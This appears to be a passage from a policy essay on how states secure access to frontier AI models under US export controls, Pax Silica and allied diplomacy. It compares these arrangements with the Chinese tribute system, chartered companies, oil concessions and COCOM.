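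That newspaper sees the double membership as part of Kazakhstan's "multi-vector" policy of keeping practical relations with several powers at once. It asks whether anything WAICO requires of Kazakhstan conflicts with a particular Pax Silica project. That is a better test than the draft letter's, because belonging to a Chinese-led forum does not in itself leak technology, while Chinese equipment in the Ekibastuz data centre might.

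Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American reactor operators received, second only to Canada. It also produces copper, titanium and beryllium, and the mining company Eurasian Resources Group plans to make 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. American officials courted Kazakhstan for these reasons and announced it as the first Central Asian member. Expelling Kazakhstan would not end the uranium contracts, but would push a large mineral supplier towards China, which already controls much of the world's mineral processing.

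This gives Kazakhstan some protection against the draft letter but little against the licensing office. If it lost Pax Silica membership, it would lose a share in projects that mostly do not exist yet, but without licences its half-built data centre at Ekibastuz would have no processors. It would be odd for the administration to refuse licences because of WAICO when it has been willing to sell China H200s, the chip in Kazakhstan's supercomputers. It would have a stronger case for withholding the GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin, the newer chips at the centre of Kazakhstan's plans for Ekibastuz.

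## How states obtain frontier models, and the developer's place between them

Even if Washington licenses the processors for Ekibastuz, Kazakhstan will still need models to run on them. A foreign state can rent a frontier model through a commercial interface, sign a government contract for special terms, have a supplier install a copy inside the country, or download a model with open weights. These routes differ mainly in who can stop the service.

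### Four routes to a model

Most governments rent access to frontier models. A ministry's software sends requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, which return the model's answers. The model's weights (its trained parameters) never leave the supplier, so the supplier can immediately close one account or all of them.

A government contract usually relies on the same servers but may add terms on price and data, or access that the public does not get. Anthropic's invitation-only Project Glasswing gave organisations a model with fewer safeguards to look for flaws in their own systems. About 200 firms were using it in early June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, adds that these firms and other users came from more than 15 countries. A developer can promise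 such customers notice or compensation, but it cannot promise to defy an American order. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that the businesses and government users who lost access in June 2026 had no contractual remedy.

A supplier can also install a model in the customer's country. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced such a service for German public bodies, to run on Microsoft's technology in an SAP subsidiary's data centres. Local hosting keeps data in the country but does less to secure access to the model, because the company providing the software and updates may still have to obey American law. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* records that France's digital minister complained in 2025 of "sovereignty-washing" by American cloud companies with European partners.

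Downloading a model with open weights avoids this dependence, but the largest ones need many machines. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter it takes up 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so just loading it would take 35 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that suitable national infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

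British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models in a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability. A state that falls back on open weights would therefore have a capable system for most office work but a noticeably weaker one for cyber defence. It should also keep its own copy of the weights, since Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models in July.

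| Route | Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the state has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interface | The supplier's servers | The developer, the cloud company or their government | Nothing |
| Government contract | Usually the supplier's servers | The developer, the cloud company or their government | Any notice or compensation in the contract |
| Copy hosted at home | A data centre in the country | Whoever runs or updates it, and that company's government | The data and perhaps the machines, but the model only if the state holds the weights |
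| Open weights | Any sufficiently powerful machines | Nobody after the download, though the developer can withhold the next version | The model |

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days with developers' most capable models before trusted partners get them. A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing members.

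On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, including Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut both models down for everyone but kept its older models available.

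The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed some software flaws and produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. It said every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself, so they do not settle the matter. Whoever was right, a foreign hospital using Fable could not influence either side.

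Allied governments turned to Washington for wider access to frontier models. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed this with American officials, mainly the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. They talked about "trusted partners", which one diplomat said might be countries or companies. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were due to join the leaders for lunch two days later.

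On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. The exemption did not cover Fable. Anthropic then restored access to Mythos for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

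Commerce withdrew all the June controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when they could have it.

Anthropic made promises in exchange. Sobhan reports that, according to Lutnick, the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could bring the controls back. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, a share of its computing power and early copies of its reports on misuse. Some of this extended work the two sides had been doing for nearly two years, but the company was still giving the government information and services to keep selling abroad.

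### The legal basis and the rules since

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence from that moment, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. BIS had used such letters before to stop chip sales to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' hacking skills gave BIS a factual basis for concern, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, including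 Canadians and Britons.

It was also unclear what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026) considers the possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have restricted the company's foreign researchers but not ordinary users. The government could also treat dangerous answers, such as working attack code, as controlled information, but a total ban would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was in dispute. Treating any remote use of the model as an export is the hardest position to defend. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access,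 which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has since withdrawn the order, so the courts may never rule on that argument, and the department can still claim the power.

No licence is now needed for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A BIS rule of 15 November 2026 covers remote use of advanced chips and servers, which narrows the gap that had let Chinese companies rent them in third countries. The announcement (BIS, 2026) does not mention models. For models, there is the voluntary review and whatever the government asks of developers. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) called the result an ad hoc regulatory environment. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the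 administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign government therefore has no published rule to consult and has to ask the developer, which may have to ask Washington.

### What the allies did about it

President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". The European Union was also asking for access to Mythos, so it wanted both to depend less on American models and to have the best one. Both wishes are reasonable for a state that cannot build an equal model soon but has to defend its networks now.

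*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same frustration before the alliance met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. American agencies were testing Mythos for defence and espionage, while only a few allies, including Britain, had at first been able to evaluate it. The allies were expected to say almost nothing officially on the subject at the summit. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers and that the ban had made open models more attractive. They may have been looking, but moving a bank's systems to another model takes much longer than nineteen days, and many customers probably returned to Fable on 1 July.

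Britain's case is the best evidence on whether a close ally can secure its position. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review before giving the institute new models, "because they're American companies". Trump said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere with American models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), drawing on British and American press reports, says that the companies did not object and that Anthropic restricted the institute's work on Mythos 5.1.

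Washington reversed its decision within about three weeks. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for Britain, and it does show that a valued ally can get a decision changed. But Britain regained only the access it had in September, and it had to wait for the White House to change its mind. That access was for safety testing, which also helps the developers. A guarantee that the National Health Service could keep using a model would be a much larger concession.

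No state appears to have won a binding guarantee of continued access to frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that governments seek one through diplomacy, as they do for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they are imposed, exceptions for allies and remedies if supply stops. The G7 discussion touched only on the exceptions for allies.

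### Agreements that developers make themselves

Developers also sign agreements directly with governments. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help states build data centres, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens and start funds for local companies. In return, partner countries were to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI said it would coordinate with the US government. The Emirati campus was the first project. A plan for Norway followed in July. OpenAI and its partners promised priority to Norwegian start-ups and researchers and offered spare capacity to the rest of northern Europe. Norway's main attraction was its cheap hydroelectric power.

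Schools are another common subject of these agreements. Estonia agreed in 2025 to bring a version of ChatGPT into its schools. El Salvador made a similar agreement for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, and Iceland began a pilot that gave teachers Anthropic's Claude. The company supplies accounts and training, and in return it gets pupils who learn on its product and an endorsement it can show to other governments. Neither side commits much at first, but a ministry will find it harder to switch once it has trained its teachers on one system.

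In 2025 Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covering subjects such as public services, research and security. Such memoranda are statements of intent, so a government that relied on one for its supply of models would have little to enforce.

How much Washington has to approve depends on what the company is providing. A school in Tallinn needs no American licence to use ChatGPT, but OpenAI's partners in Abu Dhabi need one for the processors, without which their building would have no computing equipment. Since June, developers have also been asking the government about customers for models with strong hacking abilities, even where no licence is formally required. A company can therefore negotiate a school programme largely alone, but it needs the administration's agreement to offer a defence ministry its best model.

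### Merchants, island lords and chartered companies

The Chinese tribute system had no intermediary quite like the AI developer. Much of the silk and porcelain the emperor gave away came from state workshops and kilns. Private weavers and potters made most of the goods that merchants traded, but no weaver in Suzhou could have cut off Korea's supply, because thousands of others made the same cloth. Three kinds of intermediary in the region come nearest to a modern developer.

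From 1757 the Qing confined European trade to the port of Canton, where only a few licensed Chinese firms, known as the hong merchants, could deal with European ships. One of them stood surety for each ship, which made it liable to the government for the duties and the crew's behaviour. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu threatened hong merchants with execution to make the British give up their opium. Anthropic's promise to report malicious users puts it in a mild version of this position, since the government controls foreign buyers through the seller. But the hong merchants sold tea that other people had grown, so the court could replace one firm with another without losing any tea, whereas Commerce could not have replaced Anthropic with another seller of Fable.

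The Sō family, lords of the island of Tsushima between Korea and Japan, had more freedom. Their island grew little rice, so they lived largely on trade with Korea, and an agreement of 1609 allowed them twenty ships a year. They served the shogun and also held a recognised place in Korea's hierarchy. Because the two courts had little direct contact, the Sō could control what each heard. After Hideyoshi's war, Korea wanted a letter from the shogun before it would restore relations. The Sō forged one, then altered the Korean reply to match.

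A retainer exposed the forgeries in the 1630s. The shogun exiled him but kept the Sō in place, presumably because he still needed somebody who could deal with Korea, and sent monks to supervise their letters. Washington treated Anthropic similarly in June, keeping it in business as an intermediary but requiring it to report more. A developer knows a great deal that its foreign customers do not, such as how strong its next model is or what the government has privately asked of it. But it could not deceive two governments about each other for long, because Lutnick can talk to the French directly.

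European chartered companies are the closest match to AI developers, because they dealt with foreign rulers in their own names. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 let it make treaties, build forts and keep soldiers in Asia on behalf of the Dutch Republic. In 1656 its envoys kowtowed to the Qing emperor in Beijing, and he allowed the Dutch to send an embassy once every eight years. So a company could enter the tribute system as something like a vassal.

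The chartered companies also show that a home state may take over a company's foreign dealings once they matter to it. Parliament first regulated the English East India Company's government in India in 1773, set up a board to supervise it in 1784, and took India from it in 1858. The company had an army for most of those 85 years, and distance let it act before London heard. Anthropic has no army and no such distance from its government. Commerce's order reached it on a Friday evening, and it complied the same day. But Anthropic knows how to make its next model, and no state gained that kind of knowledge by dissolving a trading company.

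### The oil concession

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares today's AI suppliers with the American and British oil companies in the Middle East in the last century. Under a concession, a government gave a foreign company exclusive rights to look for and produce oil in an area in exchange for royalties. Both the oil companies and the AI suppliers have presented their deals as national partnerships. Aramco, the American company in Saudi Arabia, hired historians to write about its part in building the country. Nvidia tells governments that every country needs "sovereign AI" and then sells them the chips.

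Oil companies needed a resource that lay under the host country's land, whereas an AI developer brings the valuable resource with it. The paper acknowledges this difference, which changes the balance of power considerably. Iran could nationalise its oil industry in 1951 because the wells were in Iran. Britain responded with a boycott, and two years later a coup with British and American support overthrew the prime minister. Possessing the wells gave Iran something to bargain with but did not make it safe. A government that seized a local data centre would get the processors, but not a model that runs in Virginia or the next version of a model hosted locally.

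After nationalisation, oil states still depended on foreign experts, because oil companies had mostly taught local workers to operate particular suppliers' equipment. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes the same risk in AI training. Nvidia's tools for building models are open source, but using them in a finished service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per processor per year. A state that licensed 1,000 processors would pay at least $4.5 million a year and train its engineers in one company's methods. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on how much they train Saudis, employ them and do research in the kingdom. A ministry could similarly judge a school or data-centre agreement by whether local people will be able to run a different model when the agreement ends.

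In Iran, the oil company settled quarrels over royalties with formulas, which treated political disputes as calculations and kept control of the oil out of the negotiations. Negotiators who focus on the price of a ChatGPT subscription or the number of free accounts could similarly fail to address who is allowed to switch the service off.

### Who stands in the emperor's place

The US government comes nearest to the emperor's position for closed American models. It decides which foreigners may use the most sensitive models, it can act without publishing criteria, and allies appeal to it when it refuses. Beijing could take the same position over closed Chinese models. Neither government can recall an open model from a ministry that has stored the weights, so neither has an emperor's power over open models.

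The emperor could give as well as refuse, but Washington mostly just permits access. It had no copy of Fable to hand to the French, and it depends on Anthropic to build the model, run it and want French customers. Anthropic can also refuse the government, as it did when it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, though a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

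Suppliers can also cut off foreign customers without a government order, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it chose to end an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. Microsoft or Anthropic can refuse a customer, as an emperor could, even if Washington would accept that customer, but neither can keep serving one that Washington has forbidden. If a state makes an agreement only with the developer, a letter from the US government can end it suddenly. An agreement only with Washington would let the state buy access, but would not oblige any developer to sell it.

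## Recognition, rank and exclusive loyalty: what matches and what does not

Scholars compared Washington with the Chinese court long before any government needed American permission to use a language model. The fullest comparison is *The American Tributary System* (2013), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. He argues that the United States gives its allies and partners military protection and access to its market, and in return wants them to recognise it as the leading power and copy its political forms and ideas. Khong considered this the most successful tributary system the world had seen.

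### Khong's six parallels

A 2018 summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, where Khong was then teaching, lists six parallels. Khong dates the American system from 1898, when the United States went to war with Spain.

| Parallel | Imperial China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of special standing | Sinocentrism, with Confucianism as its moral basis | Exceptionalism, with liberal democracy as its moral basis |
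| Hierarchy | States that wanted trade accepted a lower status | Few states presume to deal with Washington as an equal |
| Closeness through imitation | Vassals nearest to Chinese culture got more missions | Liberal democracies stand nearest the centre |
| Ritual | Missions, the kowtow, tribute, investiture | State, official and working visits, and speeches to Congress |
| Little coercion | The court wanted prestige and moral recognition | States join voluntarily, and America's wars are with outsiders |
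| Use at home | Foreign envoys raised the emperor's standing | Foreign visitors raise the president's standing |

Khong also used fifteen indicators to measure how close states were to the United States, and found that the inner circles were overwhelmingly liberal democracies. This describes American alliances well, but it doesn't show that states become closer to the United States by imitating it. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and South Korea spent decades under military rulers while American troops defended it.

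He accepts that the two systems differ. Imperial China had little interest in dominating anyone beyond Asia and never built institutions like the World Bank, whereas the United States has more than 700 military bases around the world. He counts the Chinese system as lasting over 1,800 years, which assumes that Han and Qing diplomacy were one system, and historians such as Perdue doubt that there was a system at all.

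History News Network's *Can China Legitimate Its Would-Be Hegemony in Asia?* disputes the American half of the comparison, arguing that Germany and Japan are allies, not subjects, because they can leave. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, the Philippines ended the American bases in 1992, and Washington punished neither. This is a good argument against calling the United States an empire, but a weaker one against Khong, because China's vassals could leave too. The Ming sent no fleet when Japan stopped sending missions, and the Qing did nothing effective when Siam stopped.

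The Chinese half of the comparison has weaknesses too. South China Morning Post's *What would Chinese hegemony look like?* takes up Khong's point that the dynasties never required other states to copy their government. They left foreigners to notice the merits of Chinese civilisation, so the second American demand has no close Chinese precedent. Hui (2023), in *‘Getting Asia right’*, objects to treating China's presumed hegemony as an ideal case for correcting a Eurocentric field, since this may only replace one bias with another. Khong's portrayal of a gentle China is open to that objection, given that the Ming invaded Vietnam in 1406 and the Qing invaded Korea in 1636.

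In a later workshop paper, *The End of the U.S. Tributary System?*, Khong (2019) wrote that Indonesia or India would want the same recognition if either were the strongest power. This creates a further difficulty that he did not intend, because if he is right, leading powers commonly want recognition and the Chinese example adds little to the explanation. He expected China to want recognition too if it led an order, but not to care how its followers governed themselves.

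In AI, the United States already behaves much like the Chinese-led order that Khong imagined. It has licensed large numbers of chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and none of the published terms requires elections. The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration do profess a belief in private enterprise, which is the closest any of them comes to imitation. In its access deals, the United States therefore asks for recognition, the first of Khong's two tributes, but has mostly dropped the second, imitation.

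### Tribute as an accusation

Khong used the word for a system he thought worked well. Since Trump returned to office in 2025, other writers have used it as a complaint. That summer, the journalist and China specialist Richard McGregor compared visits to the White House with visits to the emperor's court in the Lowy Institute's *How Donald Trump has turned the White House into his Imperial Court*. Japan had accepted a 15 percent tariff and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and Trump called the money "a signing bonus". McGregor noticed that neither Japan nor the other visitors had confirmed the details or agreed to spend the money as Trump directed. He thought this also resembled imperial China, where much of the homage had become ritual.

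Chellaney (2025), in *Trump's tariffs exact 'tribute' more coercive than China's Belt and Road*, focuses on the pressure behind such promises, arguing that Washington now uses tariffs, sanctions and investment rules against allies as well as adversaries. The political scientist Stephen Walt (2026) offers a theory of this behaviour in *The Predatory Hegemon*. He defines a predatory hegemon as one that cares about getting more than its partner from every deal. It would rather gain 1 while the partner loses 1 than gain 3 while the partner gains 5.

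Walt gives the old Sinocentric order as an example, though he admits that scholars disagree about whether it was consistently exploitative. The early Ming court does not fit his definition, because it knowingly gave most vassals more than they brought. His account of ritual is closer to the Chinese record. He argues that repeated public deference discourages resistance by making the leading power look too strong to oppose, and his examples include the gold crown that South Korea's president gave Trump. He also notes that influential people in the Emirates and elsewhere bought billions of dollars of tokens from the Trump family's cryptocurrency business at about the time the Emirates secured special access to advanced chips. The timing suggests a link but does not prove that the purchases paid for the access.

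OpenCanada's *Trump's foreign policy is not transactional. It is tributary* (2026) argues that a transactional president would negotiate with other states, whereas Trump expects them to submit. But historical vassals both submitted and negotiated. In 993, for example, Goryeo's negotiator submitted to the Liao and gained land up to the Yalu River.

Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, puts Beijing at the centre instead. He made the claim in a Bloomberg interview, reported in May in *Ray Dalio says China’s ascent ushers in era of ‘tribute system’* (Westin and Dufner, 2026), and then at length in an essay, *The Tribute System*. He argues that America's handling of Iran's seizure of the Strait of Hormuz convinced Asian leaders that the American public would not endure a war to protect them, while export earnings have given China's companies and banks enormous buying power.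 Leaders are therefore travelling to Beijing to make deals with Xi Jinping, which Dalio describes as paying tribute. He thinks the change is at a very early stage. Fortune sums up the order he expects as hierarchical but nonmilitary.

Dalio's evidence is thin, because leaders who want trade have always visited large economies, and many of the same leaders have been to Washington. The commentator Arnaud Bertrand, in *Is Ray Dalio correct that China is reviving the tribute system?*, also thinks Dalio has the mechanism wrong. Dalio stresses pressure, but Bertrand says the court paid for recognition and kept vassals by making the relationship too valuable to leave, so that "the stick is taking the carrot away". He sees the same method in China's limits on trade with Australia in 2020 and with Japan after its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about a war over Taiwan. China's treatment of Japan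 after the fight at Ningbo in 1523 fits this account. But Bertrand leaves out the invasions. Dalio acknowledges that China sometimes used force or took control of border states, so he is closer to the historical record on that point.

The two sides are looking at different goods. States go to Beijing for Chinese trade but need Washington for the best chips and closed models. The centuries when several emperors competed for Korea's homage are therefore a better guide to AI access than the Ming at its height.

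### Rank

The American framework of January 2025 came closest to a Chinese schedule of vassals, because it gave each group of countries a published allowance, measured in chips rather than embassies. Conduct could change the allowance in both systems. The Ming halved Ryukyu's missions after its delegates committed crimes in Fujian, and a middle-group government could double its chip cap by signing a security agreement. Lower-ranked parties also complained under both systems, as Ryukyu did about its missions and the European Commission did about the tiers.

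The Chinese courts also made rank visible. The Qing gave the king of Korea a gold seal with a turtle on top, while the kings of Vietnam and Ryukyu got gilded silver ones with a camel. The American tiers had no such marks, but countries resented the label "second-tier" enough that the Trump administration cited it when it dropped the framework.

The criteria for high rank differed more. Under the Ming, dress, manners and classical learning helped Korea and Ryukyu rank highly. The sociologist Salvatore Babones, in *Sovereignty in the Millennial World-System*, proposes a modern equivalent, an "American tianxia" (from the Chinese for "all under heaven"), in which a state's real sovereignty depends on its closeness to American power. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form his inner ring and share some influence over the system. The European members of NATO and America's East Asian allies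 come next. They keep much of their domestic authority but cede most foreign policy decisions. All other states claim full sovereignty but often cannot exercise it.

The chip tiers match only the inner ring. All four countries in that ring were among the eighteen favoured countries, but so was Ireland, which is neutral. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle group with Switzerland and India. Washington probably ranked countries more by their place in the industry and how far it trusted them to keep chips from leaking than by their loyalty. A government can improve its export controls much faster than it can change its culture, so a low rank should be easier to escape in AI than in the tribute system.

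Ranking buyers also gives outsiders a reason to pose as insiders. Bertrand describes people who invented countries so they could present themselves as envoys, and a Javanese delegation in 1438 that included three men from Fujian. The Ming used tallies to catch such impostors. A chip buyer barred from a licence has the same reason to set up a front company in a country that can get one, so American inspectors have to look for the real owner.

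Rank fits in part. The match was close while the framework was in force, but it has been loose since May 2025, when countries lost a table in which they could look up their rank. Some ranking remains in the June 2026 exemptions for "trusted partners" and in the list of ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, but a country left out of either cannot look up why.

### Recognition

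Investiture strengthened one claimant against his rivals within the vassal country. Ji-Young Lee argues that rulers sought it for this reason.

No known AI deal makes a ruler legitimate. The chip export licences that Washington granted in November 2025 name the companies G42 and Humain, not the rulers of the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and neither ruler needed the chips to make his title lawful. An elected government gets its authority from voters. If it fell, its successor could ask for the same licences and would not need the Commerce Department's approval to be legitimate.

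Diplomatic recognition of a government is a closer modern counterpart to investiture, but its force is also limited. When the United States recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president in 2019, he gained control of some Venezuelan state money abroad, but Nicolás Maduro went on governing. The Ming likewise failed to keep Gwanghaegun from the Korean throne.

A deal can still lend prestige. Kazakhstan's President Tokayev got a place beside Xi in Shanghai, and the Saudi crown prince announced his enlarged investment pledge at the White House. A licence may do more for a company than for a president, because it lifts one firm above its domestic competitors. That could matter in domestic politics where the firm belongs to the ruling circle. When G42 won its authorisation, its chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. This is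 the closest the current deals come to investiture, but it falls far short of recognising a claimant to a disputed throne.

The supplier's side of the exchange has changed less. According to Khong's 2019 paper, a leading power wants recognition because it makes others less inclined to challenge the power and more likely to accommodate its wishes. At the G7 dinner in June 2026, allied governments and American officials discussed who should count as a trusted partner. By seeking a place on Washington's list, the allies acknowledged in practice that Washington would draw it up.

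The comparison with investiture fails to describe what the weaker ruler receives. A leader in trouble at home may want the publicity of an access deal, but the deal won't settle who governs. Ji-Young Lee's explanation is therefore less useful for access deals than for the Ming.

### Shared culture and equality in law

Vassals had to use the emperor's forms, and mistakes could be dangerous. In the 1390s the Ming founder decided that letters from Korea's new dynasty contained insults. He detained Korean envoys and demanded that Korea hand over Jeong Do-jeon, the minister he held responsible. Korean officials could understand the dispute over wording because they had studied the same classics as the emperor's secretaries.

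Nothing in the AI deals resembles this shared code. Kazakhstan and Japan signed the same short declaration, and international law makes each the legal equal of the United States. Signatories have no equivalent of the tributary practice of dating letters by the emperor's reign. The Diplomat (2018) judged that formal equality had become too embedded in international life for a new Chinese order to look much like the old one, and the argument also applies to an American order.

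Babones replies, in effect, that this equality is a fiction, pointing to the states that follow American financial sanctions against other countries and host American troops. He is right about much of the practice, but he also notes that America's wealthy allies gave up their powers voluntarily and could in principle take them back. In law a partner can refuse a term, publish its objection or ask for a treaty with remedies, whereas the king of Ryukyu could only petition. When the Siamese consul proposed in 1884 that China negotiate a treaty instead, he was asking to leave the hierarchy.

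Flattery of Trump has no fixed form, though it might look like a new common rite. According to Walt, South Korea's president gave him a crown when he visited that country, and Senegal's president praised his golf. A Ryukyuan king knew how many times to bow and which documents he would receive afterwards, whereas a modern leader must guess what will please, and the guess may be worthless under the next president.

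Partners do not describe themselves as inferiors, either. The Lee Kuan Yew School's summary says that America's allies prefer to be called friends or partners, though many accept the image of a hub with spokes. In Kang's account, Korea and Vietnam went further and believed that China's higher rank was right. A supplier has little reason to expect an access deal to produce a similar belief that would hold a partner through hard times. The comparison fails on shared culture and legal status.

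### Exclusivity

*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the State Department's draft letter of August 2026: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Stanciuc points out that the framework is non-binding and the letter is an attempt to fill the gap.

Chinese courts often asked for less than exclusive loyalty. A History News Network article describes their influence over vassals' foreign policy as mild. Korea exchanged embassies with the shogun, and Vietnam took tribute from Laos. In the 1860s, when France and the United States complained to Beijing about attacks on their people in Korea, Qing officials replied that Korea ran its own affairs.

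At other times they were strict. The Liao made Goryeo break with the Song, and the Qing made Korea and Ryukyu give up their Ming seals. In 1459 the Ming rebuked the Korean king for granting titles to Jurchen chiefs who already held Ming titles.

In all these cases the court objected to a second source of titles, and much less to trade and ordinary visits. The draft letter follows the strict pattern, because it treats China's AI organisation as a rival source of membership. As with the Liao demand for the calendar, the stronger side can easily see compliance. As reported, the letter does not cover Chinese equipment in a member's data centres, which matters more for the security of American chips than membership does.

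The Cold War system of export controls is a better model for that problem. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which later included Japan, met in Paris and agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to ask the others, and any one of them could block the sale. COCOM had no treaty, so each member enforced the lists through its own law.

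COCOM restricted trade in certain goods but not its members' other relations. Britain recognised the People's Republic of China in January 1950, just as the committee was starting work. Members could also change the rules, whereas vassals had no say over the emperor's calendar. During the Korean War, members applied stricter lists to China than to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the stricter treatment of China in 1957 and others followed.

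The United States did threaten countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. A 1951 law required the president to end American aid to them, but presidents regularly made exceptions for allies. Enforcement also had gaps. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The export papers described simpler machines. After the sale came to light in 1987, Congress barred the two companies responsible from the American market for three years.

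COCOM's members mostly made the restricted goods themselves, which makes it a natural model for Japan or the Netherlands. Kazakhstan, as a buyer, looks more like neutral Switzerland. In 1951 the Swiss quietly agreed with an American negotiator to limit strategic exports to the Soviet bloc, because Swiss industry needed American supplies, but they did not join COCOM or give up neutrality. A similar arrangement would let Kazakhstan attend meetings in Shanghai so long as no American chip, or computing time on one, reached a barred Chinese user. Stanciuc reports that Pax Silica already pushes its members towards coordinated export controls, so a list of restricted goods would suit it better than a ban on membership.

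The demand for exclusivity partly fits the tribute model. It resembles what rival emperors asked of Korea, but the Ming and Qing usually asked for less, and COCOM is a better guide to writing the condition into an access deal.

### Partial acceptance

Kazakhstan publicly signed agreements with Washington and Beijing within three weeks. Goryeo divided its loyalties between the Song and the Liao, and Ryukyu served both China and Satsuma but hid its subordination to Satsuma from China. Kazakhstan wants technology, while Goryeo wanted land, safety and gifts, but both got something from each side.

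These cases suggest that if Washington turns the draft letter into a rule, Kazakhstan will look for a way to comply on paper. It might send a junior official to the Chinese organisation's meetings, or stop describing itself as a member, while keeping its working contacts. Goryeo kept up some dealings with the Song after promising the Liao to end them. Kazakhstan is more likely to end these contacts if the United States can inspect them and is prepared to withhold licences for Ekibastuz.

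Satsuma wanted the Ryukyu king's relationship with China to continue because the islands gave it a way to obtain Chinese goods. China cannot freely buy the best American chips, so it may likewise prefer to have Kazakhstan inside Pax Silica, because that would put a large stock of Nvidia processors just across the border. There is no public evidence that Chinese users are getting barred computing power this way. Still, American officials would do better to watch the data centre's customers than the seating plan in Shanghai.

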